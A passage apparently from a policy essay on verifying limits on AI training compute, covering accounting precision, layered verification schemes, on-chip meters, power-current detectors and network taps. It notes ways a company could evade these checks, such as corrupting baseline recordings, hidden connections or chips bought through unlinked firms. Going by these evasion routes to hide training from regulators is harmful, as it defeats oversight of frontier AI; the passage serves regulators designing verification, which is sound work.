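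The accounts would have to be precise. If Larkfield had 100,000 H100 chips running all year, it would have 876 million chip-hours. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 70 million of those, or about 8 percent, so an accounting error of 10 percent could hide the training of a frontier model. With a million chips, the error would have to be below 0.8 percent to rule this out.

Most research on this problem concerns treaties between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One would rely on security features in the chips, and two would use devices attached to the chips, such as network monitors and power sensors. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and intelligence gathering. Governments could use these three with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats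 to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for technical checks that aren't ready, and that the same approaches could apply to domestic regulation. Verification should be easier for a government to carry out on a company than on another state, but the government would first need a legal right to enter data centers and install equipment.

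Of the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari reviews, some, such as cloud billing records, are usable today, while others, such as on-chip meters that count operations, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the work had begun in early 2026, regulators could rely on the meters sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

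Sensors outside the chip may be ready sooner. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that one Nvidia chip drew while idle, while answering requests and while training a small model. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically after three seconds.

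The result is impressive, but it comes from a single chip. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though an inspector could look for many chips raising the alarm at the same time. Kimpson also found that a company able to corrupt the original recordings of permitted work could make the monitor miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. An inspector would therefore have to supervise those recordings closely.

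Network monitors could supply the evidence for Cankaya's random checks. In an April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, he puts the upfront cost of monitoring a data center's external connections at less than 0.01 percent of the facility's cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic between chips would be harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering and leaving a data center. The proposal does not cover how to analyze the records or how to make sure that the building has no secret connection.

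Ansari argues that this equipment only has to make tampering evident, not impossible. Nuclear inspectors use the same standard. A regulator could begin without new equipment by comparing a developer's declared training runs with its cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use, and asking about any large difference. That would probably expose a secret model that Larkfield had trained on its own chips, but not one trained on chips bought through a company that nobody had connected to Larkfield.
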